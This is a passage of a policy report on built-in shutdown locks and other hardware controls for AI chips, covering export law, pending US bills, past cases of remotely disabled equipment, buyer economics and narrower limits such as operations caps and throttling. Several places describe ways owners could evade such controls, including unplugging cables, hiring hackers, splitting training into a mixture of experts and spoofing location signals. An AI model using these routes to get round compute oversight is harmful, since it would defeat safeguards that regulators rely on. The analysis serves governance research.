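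Restricting sales of ASML's machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, works more slowly. Refusing to sell one to a factory limits what the factory can make years from now, but doesn't affect the machines it already owns.

China has been working around each of these points. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, even though American controls were meant to prevent this. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls of December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has already adapted by using a slower kind of memory, which China can make itself, in about half of its 2026 chips.

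China will have more trouble replacing the lithography machines. SMIC, its leading chip factory operator, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, and Epoch thinks China probably won't produce its own until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new chips.

A secret factory is even less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think one for frontier chips is infeasible because it would be so large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for some years. But the concentration that makes a mandate possible won't last forever. Ansari warns that developing and spreading chip controls could take about as long as the concentration lasts, so a government that waited for a crisis might act too late.

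### The bills before Congress

No country is known to require a shutdown lock on AI chips. The closest American measure would be the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 5 December 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

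One permitted option is a periodic audit at the buyer's site, with nothing added to the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a smuggler could move chips around before inspectors arrived.

The bill would not authorize anyone to stop a chip, even one found in the wrong country. It also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. A heartbeat licence would have trouble meeting that test, since nobody has built a working prototype of an embedded off-switch. Even a Secretary of Commerce who wanted to require heartbeat licences would probably need a new law to do so.

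Congressional leaders plan to attach the act to the annual defence authorization bill along with two others, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
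- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected that the controls threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence authorization every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance. An advocate interviewed for Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) was more cautious, and put the chance that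 at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent.

The bills would have opposite effects on a global pause. The MATCH Act would slow the growth of Chinese chip production, which helps to keep *u* small. The AI Overwatch Act would keep powerful American chips, which could one day have the lock, out of China. Chinese companies would then have more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips would not have the lock.

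### Can export law bind everyone?

Export law can't cover as many chips as Buterin wants, because most AI chips end up in the United States. If 72 percent of new compute stays there, a lock on only exported chips could cover at most 28 percent, and part of that 28 percent is compute that China makes for itself. A pause would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's compute running, and most of it would belong to the United States, which ordered the lock. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies already own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute.

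Manufacturers' record suggests they would make two versions of a chip rather than install the lock in every one. Nvidia and AMD have designed special chips, including the H800, the H20 and the MI308X, to comply with American export controls, while selling better ones elsewhere. They could just as easily make a locked chip for export and an unlocked one for the domestic market.

The purpose of export law also conflicts with a global signature. American officials want to refuse chips to China and keep them for American companies and their allies. A lock that stopped everyone's chips together would not help them do this, so they would prefer chip-by-chip licences like those CNAS proposed.

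The export control system could still be useful. Officials have learned to define which chips count as advanced, trace them through the supply chain, and get Dutch and Japanese firms to follow shared rules. The same governments could agree that no factory in their countries will make an unlocked AI chip for any customer, domestic or foreign. This would regulate manufacturing rather than exports, and it would need new laws in at least the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

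Militaries would be the hardest customers to include. Exempting them would barely reduce coverage. If 1 percent of new compute went to armed forces without the lock, a 90 percent cut in running compute would still be possible after about 2.6 years. But the exempt chips would then make up about a tenth of all the compute still running in a pause, and they would belong to the owners Buterin most wants to stop. Taiwan relies on American military support, so it could hardly refuse an order for unlocked chips from the American military.

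China's absence creates a similar problem. Suppose Chinese-made chips hold 3 percent of the world's compute and other unlocked chips hold 7 percent. If a pause stops the locked 90 percent, the Chinese-made share of working compute rises from 3 percent to 30 percent. An American government would be very reluctant to let that happen, even in an emergency. It would probably insist that Huawei's chips have the lock too, and only the Chinese government can order that.

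## Remote disabling of commercial equipment in practice

A weekly lock on AI chips would be new, but companies have disabled other kinds of equipment after it left their possession, or kept the ability to. The cases below differ in four ways that matter for Buterin's pause: whether a machine stops on command or when its permission expires, whether the control affects one machine or all of them, whether owners knew about it when they bought the machine or discovered it later, and whether they accepted it or looked for a way around it.

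### Commands sent from a distance

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* puts the value at £4 million. GPS equipment on the machines showed some of them travelling more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the looters tried to start the combine harvesters, they found them remotely locked. According to Farm Equipment, the dealership, Agrotek, had locked them.

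Both articles rely on CNN, which got the story from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. If his account is right, the lock worked at first, but the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it. It is unclear whether they succeeded. The businessman said the looters could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. Similar sales of disabled AI chips would hardly matter during a pause, because chips sold for parts would no longer be computing.

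The writer Cory Doctorow was more critical of the story than most people who shared it. In Pluralistic's *Molly Crabapple's 'Here Where We Live Is Our Country'* (2026), he objects that anyone could do to farmers anywhere what the dealership did to the looters. The technology cannot distinguish thieves from honest farmers, so whose equipment is disabled depends on who sends the command.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested whether its own buses could be disabled remotely. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, to isolate them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that only the Yutong bus can receive software updates over the air, and that a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card gives access to the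 control system for the bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

Yutong disagrees. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Ruter's account of the connection is more convincing because Ruter examined an actual bus. However, Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus.

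Buyers reacted to the possibility alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter would introduce stricter security requirements and anti-hacking measures, and Nordisk Bil reported that the Danish operator Movia had begun to review its own digital risks. Ruter also found the bus easy to protect, because all of the bus's critical functions share a single outside connection. The operator can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals and inspect each update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects protection to become harder as manufacturers integrate bus systems more closely.

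A firewall would block an off command to an AI chip, but a chip with a heartbeat licence would still stop running if it didn't receive new signatures.

Solar inverters have caused similar worries on a larger scale. An inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and grids use, and many have an internet connection for monitoring. In 2025, Reuters reported that people who examined Chinese inverters had found communication devices that the manufacturers hadn't declared. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* notes that Reuters' sources did not disclose which manufacturers or how many products were involved. Nobody reported that a manufacturer had used these devices to switch anything off. However, the Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow had more than half of the world market in 2023, so a command to a large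 share of inverters could in theory cause blackouts.

The US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. According to SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*, an inverter generally escapes the listing only if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and meets a domestic-component cost threshold of 65 percent through 2028 and 75 percent from 2029. The rule therefore applies to German inverters as well as Chinese ones, whether or not anyone has found a suspicious device in them.

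### Locks that need no command

Some equipment is built to stop by itself under certain conditions. The German-Japanese company DMG Mori makes computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough for aircraft parts and weapons. According to its *Export Control*, the company fits all its machines with GPS-based devices that detect relocation. The devices are meant to prevent military use if an owner resells a machine without authorization or goes bankrupt.

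The anonymous blog post *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (computerexpress2, 2017) retells a forum discussion started by someone whose company had bought eight Mori milling machines and moved them to another of its plants. The machines then refused to run until the owner entered an unlock code. The manufacturer reportedly blamed a new requirement in American law. This secondhand story is thin evidence, but it fits the manufacturer's own description. It also illustrates a false alarm, since the lawful owner had only moved the machines between its own plants.

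A relocation lock does not stop a machine that is never moved. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools, from various manufacturers, at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80 percent had probably reached Russia before the full-scale invasion of 2022. The owner of a tool already in an arms factory had no reason to move it, whether or not the manufacturer had approved its use there.

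DMG Mori also had a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. After the invasion, it stopped production there and cut all outside IT links to Russia, which it said would make it impossible to continue local operations. But in August 2024, DMG Mori (2024) said that a few remaining employees in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-made machines without the management's knowledge. It had identified three of the buyers, all civilian companies. Outsiders took control of the factory in February 2024.

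Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024), an investigation by a Russian news outlet, cites documents that cast doubt on the company's account of its withdrawal. It is unclear whether the 122 machines had relocation devices. Even if they did, the sellers worked for the manufacturer and might have been able to obtain the codes. Similarly, an employee of a signer or chip maker could help a customer get around the lock on AI chips.

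The most contested lock of this kind was in Polish trains. In 2022, several Impuls trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag, would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. The regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie lost the use of its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*, the 20,000 pages of instructions didn't mention one. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each train, and it hired a group of Polish hackers called Dragon Sector.

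The hackers analysed the software for two months and concluded that Newag had programmed the trains not to move after spending several days in the halls of SPS and similar companies, according to Polish press coverage quoted by Just A Car Guy (2023). Some trains also locked up after travelling a million kilometres, according to Rolling Stock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source*. The hackers unlocked the trains, which returned to service in August 2022, as Railway Supply reports. They reported their discovery to the authorities, and SPS then passed on a request to investigate faults in 29 trains belonging to ten operators. The hackers made their findings public at a conference in December 2023.

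Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate* reports that Newag denies the allegations and calls them slander by competitors. Newag says that maintenance brings in only about 5 percent of its revenue, that it had no physical access to the trains after delivery, and that their control software works without an internet connection. The last two points would be a good answer to a claim that Newag sent commands to the trains, but a condition programmed before delivery could disable a train without physical access or a connection.

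Newag sued SPS and the hackers for almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. According to an article reposted by mjd.id.au (2024), Newag admitted in the lawsuit that the hackers had not modified the software in the trains' controllers. Newag argues in a white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), that only an authorized holder of the software may lawfully analyse its code, and that the hackers, SPS and the train operator were not authorized. The operator had bought the trains but not a licence for the control system. Newag later offered operators a free licence, which would let them return to the version of the software that came with the trains.

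In November 2024, solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact their dealer. heise online's *Photovoltaics* identified the manufacturer as Deye, a Chinese company that also supplies the hardware and software for the American brand Sol-Ark. Deye said that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. Its contracts forbade distributors to sell these uncertified models in the United States, and each inverter regularly checked its own authorization and displayed a warning if the check failed. Deye also said that only "a few" inverters had displayed the message, all in the United States, but BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported shutdowns in three countries.

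BornCity also reports that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, their repeated check on whether they may run differs from a heartbeat licence, because it stopped inverters that received a refusal but not those that received no answer. Engineers call this failing open. It would make a pause on AI chips almost useless, because any owner could evade the pause by unplugging a network cable.

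The households bore the consequences of a dispute between a manufacturer and its distributors. Deye referred them to their vendors and said it couldn't provide support in a country where it didn't sell inverters. Sol-Ark said the units were not its own and that it had no control over Deye's actions, but offered the owners replacements at a reduced price until the end of December.

### Machines that depend on their maker

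ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, has the remote shut-off most like a standby pause. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the machines at TSMC's factories if China invaded Taiwan. According to the Bangkok Post's version, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, ASML told Dutch government officials this when they asked about the danger. All the sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Nobody is known to have used the shut-off on a customer's machine, so there is no public evidence that it would work.

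ASML may not need to disable its machines remotely. The same sources said that the machines require such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC chairman on Chinese invasion of Taiwan* quotes Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, as saying in 2022 that an invasion would make whole factories "not operable", because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software.

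This dependence works like a heartbeat licence, with replacement parts in place of signatures. An invader could block ASML's command by unplugging the network cable, but the machine would still wear out its parts, which are harder to copy than a computer file. Stockpiled parts would keep the machines going for a while, just as saved signatures would keep a badly designed chip going. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves, so an invader who won over their engineers would have some of the necessary skills.

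ASML can also keep a close watch on its EUV machines because there are so few. An internal presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* lists 314 in operation and 26 retired. The machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can notice an interruption. Only ASML can transport them, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*. In June 2026, ASML denied reports that one had reached China. American officials told Bloomberg that they had information about ASML exporting related equipment to China, but they wouldn't show their evidence. AI chips number in the millions, and an ordinary technician can move one and keep it running for years without a visit from Nvidia. The chips would need a cryptographic licence to create the dependence that ASML's machines have without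 one.

Commercial software licensing routinely creates such a dependence. Nvidia sells software that divides one data-centre chip among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server for a limited time, and its performance drops if it doesn't renew the licence. This is a working heartbeat licence on AI hardware, but a weak one, because the customer can keep the licence server in its own building and the licence covers only the sharing software, so the chip can still do AI work without it. Intel On Demand, the scheme that Ansari compared with RAND's offline licensing, also leaves a customer who doesn't pay for the extra functions with a working processor.

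### Who could be stopped, and who resisted

The table sorts the cases by the four questions. The entry for Newag follows Dragon Sector's findings, which the company disputes.

| Equipment | What stops it | Which machines | Did owners know? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machinery | Command from the dealer | Stolen ones | Unclear | Looters sought a bypass |
| Yutong buses | Command, in theory | Any with the connection | Ruter found out by testing | Firewalls, stricter purchasing rules |
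| Inverters with undeclared links | Command, in theory | Unknown | No | Alarm among governments and industry |
| DMG Mori machine tools | Movement | Any that an owner moves | Company says so publicly | An owner asked how to unlock them |
| Newag trains | Location or distance travelled | Mainly those at rival workshops | No | Hackers unlocked them, lawsuits followed |
| Deye inverters | Failed authorization check | Those sold in the wrong country | Distributors did, households apparently not | Complaints, discounted replacements |
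| ASML machines | Command, or lack of parts | One customer's | Reported by the press, never confirmed | No known resistance |
| Nvidia's sharing software | Licence that expires | One customer's | Yes | Routine |
| Intel On Demand | Lack of a paid licence | One processor | Yes | Routine |

The Newag case is the best evidence of what happens when owners badly want their equipment back. A small outside team took two months to unlock the trains without the manufacturer's help. If a team did as well against a lock on AI chips, its client would have the chips running again two months into a one-year pause. The trains' control software presumably had much weaker protection than Petrie's security blocks would have, and the team had to restore only a few trains for each operator. But a repair shop had found that team on Google, whereas a large AI company or a military could hire hundreds of specialists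 before a pause began.

Secrecy seems to have made resistance worse. SPS hired hackers because it couldn't explain the failures, and Ruter learned what its buses could do only by testing them, whereas Nvidia's and Intel's customers know the terms when they buy. Disclosure can't fully explain the difference, because those customers also have much less to lose. They lose a feature without a licence, while a locked train can't run at all. A chip pause would be public from the start but would disable nearly all of the chip's functions, and none of these cases shows how owners would respond to that combination.

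In every case, a single company, usually the manufacturer, controls the shutoff and can use it without another organization's agreement. The cases therefore offer no evidence about whether independent signers would withhold their signatures when they should.

Nearly all of the switches also affect only particular owners. Agrotek locked the looters' harvesters but not its customers', and the Newag trains stopped working at rival workshops. ASML's shut-off comes closest to affecting everybody, because Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, but ASML could still leave its machines in other countries running. A switch is much easier to use when it can be limited in this way. Agrotek lost nothing by locking stolen harvesters, while a signer who started a global pause would stop its own country's chips too.

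Some expired certificates, like the one in Ericsson's software in 2018, have stopped many customers' equipment at once. These were accidents, and everyone involved wanted the equipment working again. A global pause would have to stop everyone's chips while some of the owners tried to restart them, which no commercial lock has had to do.

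## Whether buyers and cloud operators would accept such chips

Governments could require manufacturers to put Buterin's lock in every new AI chip, but companies would still have to be willing to buy the chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, has argued through its chief security officer, David Reber, that nobody should want anything like it, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025).

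### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Reber's main objection is to "single-point controls". Security engineers normally protect a system in layers, so that one flaw can't shut it down. A kill switch puts the power to shut down every chip in one place, which Reber calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Today, an attacker who wanted to stop the world's AI chips would have to attack many separately run data centres. If every chip needed the same three signatures each week, the attacker would only have to stop one signer from signing.

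Reber also argues that a built-in control destroys customers' trust even if nobody uses it. Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a back door that let the government read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the back door made people doubt that their systems were secure. Medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems also use Nvidia's processors, and a sudden stop in either could be dangerous.

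Some of these arguments don't apply to Buterin's lock. It would be public, give nobody access to data, and affect only industrial-scale chips, so most medical scanners would probably keep working during a pause. The best-known flaw in the Clipper Chip, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users encrypt their messages while blocking the government's access, which is more like an owner escaping a pause than a hacker causing one.

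The objection about a single point of control is much stronger. If it took two or three refusals to stop the chips, an attack would be harder, but every chip would still depend on the same group of signers. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. Buterin's lock can't be optional or under the owner's control, because its purpose is to stop owners who want to keep running their chips.

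Reber was addressing the American and Chinese governments. American lawmakers were considering tracking requirements for exported chips, and Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese a week after China summoned the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over concerns that somebody could track H20s and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator said in a statement quoted by TRT World that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for both. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs'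 *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article also notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms advising against the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Accounts differ on how binding the advice was. Business Standard cites one report that companies had received no order to stop buying, and another that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that in September the regulator told companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several had indicated they would buy tens of thousands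 of them.

The dispute can't explain why Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter before the summons. But in late August, Nvidia estimated on its earnings call that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). H20 sales that quarter came to about $50 million, according to TrendForce, or 1 to 2.5 percent of the estimate. By 2026, Nvidia assumed in its forecast that it would sell nothing to data centres in China, which had once provided up to 20 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside.

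The backdoor allegation probably explains only part of the missing orders. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition. Beijing was also urging Chinese businesses to use local suppliers (Daily Sabah, *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*), and a security scare helped that policy whether or not officials believed the allegation.

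All this happened to a chip with no known lock. Buyers of a chip with a public lock could at least read the rules and see that Washington couldn't use it against China alone. But Beijing would still need to be sure that an American company hadn't hidden a second lock in the chip.

### Foreign control and exposure of secrets

A global signature would stop the signers from singling out a country, but withholding it would still do the most harm to countries that rely on locked chips. Suppose China relies mostly on unlocked Huawei chips and India has bought locked ones from Nvidia. If a signer refused to sign, India would lose nearly all its AI compute and China would lose little.

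Some governments buy "sovereign" compute, meaning AI hardware under national control, partly to avoid depending on foreigners. Chips that need foreign signatures to keep running would defeat much of that purpose, even if the signers were fair. These governments might accept such chips if they could help choose a signer, but three signers can't represent every country that wants a say.

Chinese officials also feared that buyers would have to give the US government sensitive information, including data about their clients, according to a Reuters report cited by Business Standard. A plain weekly broadcast addresses this objection well because the chip doesn't have to send anything out. Inspectors checking for tampering would still need to enter the building, but they wouldn't need to see what the chips were computing.

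Signatures could reach chips in "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside connection, because somebody can carry them in on a storage drive. American trade associations have complained that location checks can't work in such data centres, but that objection doesn't apply to signatures.

### Resale, loans and service guarantees

If each chip needs its own licence, a second-hand buyer has to worry that the issuer won't renew it for a new owner. A global signature works for any owner, so it should do little harm to resale value in normal times.

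Lenders would have more reason to worry about a deliberate pause. A lender that accepts chips as security for a loan expects to sell them if the borrower can't pay. In a pause, the borrower's income would stop just as the chips became almost impossible to sell, and this would happen on every similar loan at once. By the end of a two-year pause, newer chips might also have made the old ones much less valuable. Lenders would probably charge more interest or ask for other security.

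Service guarantees are a problem even without a pause. Suppose a cloud company promises that its chips are available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. If a three-of-three quorum stopped the chips for two days once in 6.4 years, the downtime would average 7.5 hours a year, leaving little more than an hour for all other faults. The company could exclude these stops from its guarantee, but its customers would then bear the losses.

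### What an accidental stop would cost a cloud operator

An operator's average yearly loss from accidental stops is

yearly loss = *p* × *d* × *R*

where *p* is the chance of a stop in a given year (or the expected number, if there could be several), *d* is its length in days and *R* is revenue per day.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, last five years and rent for $3 an hour around the clock. Each chip earns $72 a day, so the fleet earns $7.2 million a day and a two-day stop would cost $14.4 million. With one stop every 6.4 years, *p* is 0.156 and the average loss is about $2.2 million a year, or $22 per chip. Over five years the loss is $112 per chip, which a 0.3 percent discount on the purchase price would offset.

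The table shows the same calculation for less reliable signers, a quorum of two, and a deliberate pause with a 1 percent chance of starting each year.

| Why the chips stop | How often | For how long | Average yearly loss per chip | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three must sign, each misses 0.1 percent of weeks | Once in 6.4 years | 2 days | $22 | 0.3 percent |
| Three of three must sign, each misses 2.5 percent of weeks | 3.8 times a year | 2 days | $547 | 6.8 percent |
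| Two of three must sign, with some shared faults | Once in 187 years | 2 days | $0.77 | 0.01 percent |
| Deliberate pause | Once in 100 years | 1 year | $263 | 3.3 percent |

Accidental stops would cost the operator little if the signers were reliable. If the operator refunded customers a tenth of their monthly bill after each stop, the discount in the first row would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. An insurer could cover a single operator's loss but would find it hard to cover many operators, because they would all claim on the same day.

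The operator's revenue is also a poor measure of what its customers would lose. A company that rents a chip for $72 a day may depend on it for work worth far more, and might pay extra for a service that couldn't stop this way.

The deliberate pause costs the operator about twelve times as much as the accidents in the first row, even at a 1 percent chance a year. Some of that cost would exist without the lock, since a government might order data centres to close in an emergency anyway. But a buyer who put the chance of a pause at 5 percent a year would want a much larger discount, about 16 percent.

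### What buyers have put up with

Buyers sometimes accept restrictions without a discount, because those who badly need chips have little power to refuse conditions. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that cloud GPUs were "sold out".

A supplier can also tighten its conditions after customers have come to depend on it. Nvidia, for example, made its once-optional Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Bloomberg, cited by Stanciuc, described the compliance changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also now requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to a report in The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to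 comment and has not published these terms.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for chips. These buyers are accepting surveillance they might resent to get chips they badly need. Requiring a weekly signature would collect less information, but unlike Fleet Intelligence it could stop their business. They might also become unwilling to accept such conditions once chips were easier to get.

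### A rule for everyone, and the maker left outside

The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, has warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies "less competitive". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would instead help them sell more, because the government could safely allow exports to places where it now fears smuggling.

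That reply would not work for a global shutdown lock, which does nothing to prevent smuggling. The Action Fund says that it doesn't want kill switches in chips either. It quotes a clause from the 2025 bill as a ban on them, though the clause says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. Even so, campaigners for chip security feel they have to promise that there will be no kill switch, so a politician who proposes one can expect strong opposition.

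Putting the lock in every chip would better address concerns about competitiveness. A manufacturer that adds it alone will lose customers to its rivals, but if all manufacturers add it, customers can't buy chips without it. Every cloud company would face the same risk of a pause and could pass the cost on in its prices.

Governments could also compensate manufacturers. CNAS suggests "advance export market commitments", in which the US Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they built the required security features. The department could, for example, promise not to extend export controls to more countries. But permission to export does little for chip companies if the lock itself leads foreign governments to tell their companies not to buy. In the H20 dispute, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China, and the large orders still didn't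 come.

A universal rule also gives any manufacturer outside it a valuable product to sell: an unlocked chip. Its main attraction would be that it kept working in a pause, when most competing chips were off. Suppose that a pause cut off 90 percent of the world's compute and the rental price of the rest rose tenfold. In a one-year pause, the chip in the earlier example would then earn $262,800 if unlocked and nothing if locked. With a 1 percent chance of a pause each year, that is worth an average of $13,140 over the chip's five-year life, or about a third of its purchase price. By comparison, protection from accidental stops was worth only $112.

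The tenfold price is a guess, and governments could reduce the advantage of unlocked chips by banning their use during a pause. A country that had stayed outside the scheme would have little reason to do so. Huawei would be the obvious seller, but its output is still too small to supply many foreign buyers.

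## One switch for all chips or limits on particular ones

Much of the resistance to a shutdown lock comes from how much computing it would stop. Many researchers who want controls in AI chips prefer granular ones, which could stop one data centre, one country's chips or one kind of computation and leave the rest running. Governments would find such controls much easier to use, and to abuse, than a global switch.

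### How the narrower controls work

CNAS and RAND proposed that each chip need an operating licence and stop working if the issuer declines to renew that licence. A licence could also cover only some of a chip's uses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might need one only for a very large training run, and could get it by passing an audit.

A cap on operations limits the computation that goes into any one model. In the flexHEG design, the guarded processor beside each chip would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, stating how many operations went into it. The next chip would add its own operations to the count and issue a new receipt. If another step would take the total over the cap, the processor would block it. The receipts also have to show where the work came from, so that shared work isn't counted twice. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends the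 result to chips B and C, which do 5 more each. The true total is 20, but B's and C's receipts both show 15, and adding them gives 30 because A's work is included in both.

O'Gara and colleagues mention a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above it. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days. The chips could then do other work, so a cap restricts models without reducing the world's compute. A developer could try to get around the cap with a "mixture of experts", a group of smaller networks that each handle some of the inputs. Petrie and colleagues warn that the chips would have no simple way to detect that the networks belonged together, though they expect smaller experts to make the whole system less capable.

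Training a frontier model also requires fast links between thousands of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit these links. With a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips into a pod whose members exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a set number, which a regulator can raise or lower. But groups of chips can train separately and share only the average of the changes each group has calculated for the model. An owner could therefore connect pods by unlocking a few chips, but would have to unlock every chip to escape a shutdown. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken link limits further.

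A location lock restricts a chip unless timed signals show that it is in a permitted area. Delaying the signals only makes the chip look farther away. A smuggler would gain more by renting a private fibre line that is faster than the ordinary internet route, which makes the chip look closer to the server than it is.

FlexHEG processors could enforce most of these limits, as well as more complicated rules, such as halting training unless the model takes an automated safety test at regular intervals. But they can check only the computation, not its purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the governance part of the flexHEG study, notes that a chip would struggle to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

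The July 2026 proposal in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* would slow AI work by restricting a chip's fast memory. A language model answers in two phases. It processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which mostly involves waiting for data. The researchers simulated Nvidia's A100 and tried four controls, each of which cut a resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times longer:

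| Control | Slowdown in processing the prompt | Slowdown in writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the cache that the whole chip shares | 80 percent | 3 percent |
| Delay access to that cache | 3 percent | 80 percent |
| Limit how often the cache can reply | 66 percent | 19 percent |
| Restrict the small memory inside each core | 63 percent | 17 percent |

The same cuts slowed six non-AI programs much less, apart from one simulation that also depends on the memory inside the cores. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. The controls also act almost instantly. The slowest of the three that the researchers timed took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or 57 millionths of a second at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

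Nobody has built these controls into a chip, and the simulations covered models answering prompts but not models being trained. The paper also allows for a signed trigger from an outside authority, but an owner could block it by unplugging a cable. A heartbeat licence would solve this if the chip slowed down whenever the licence lapsed.

### Rules for everyone and decisions about someone

The flexHEG reports distinguish a ruleset, which binds every user equally and predictably, from discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular devices more or less as it likes. An operations cap is a rule, while a per-chip licence is discretionary. A location lock lets its operator choose which places to restrict, but not which individual chips if their signals are anonymous.

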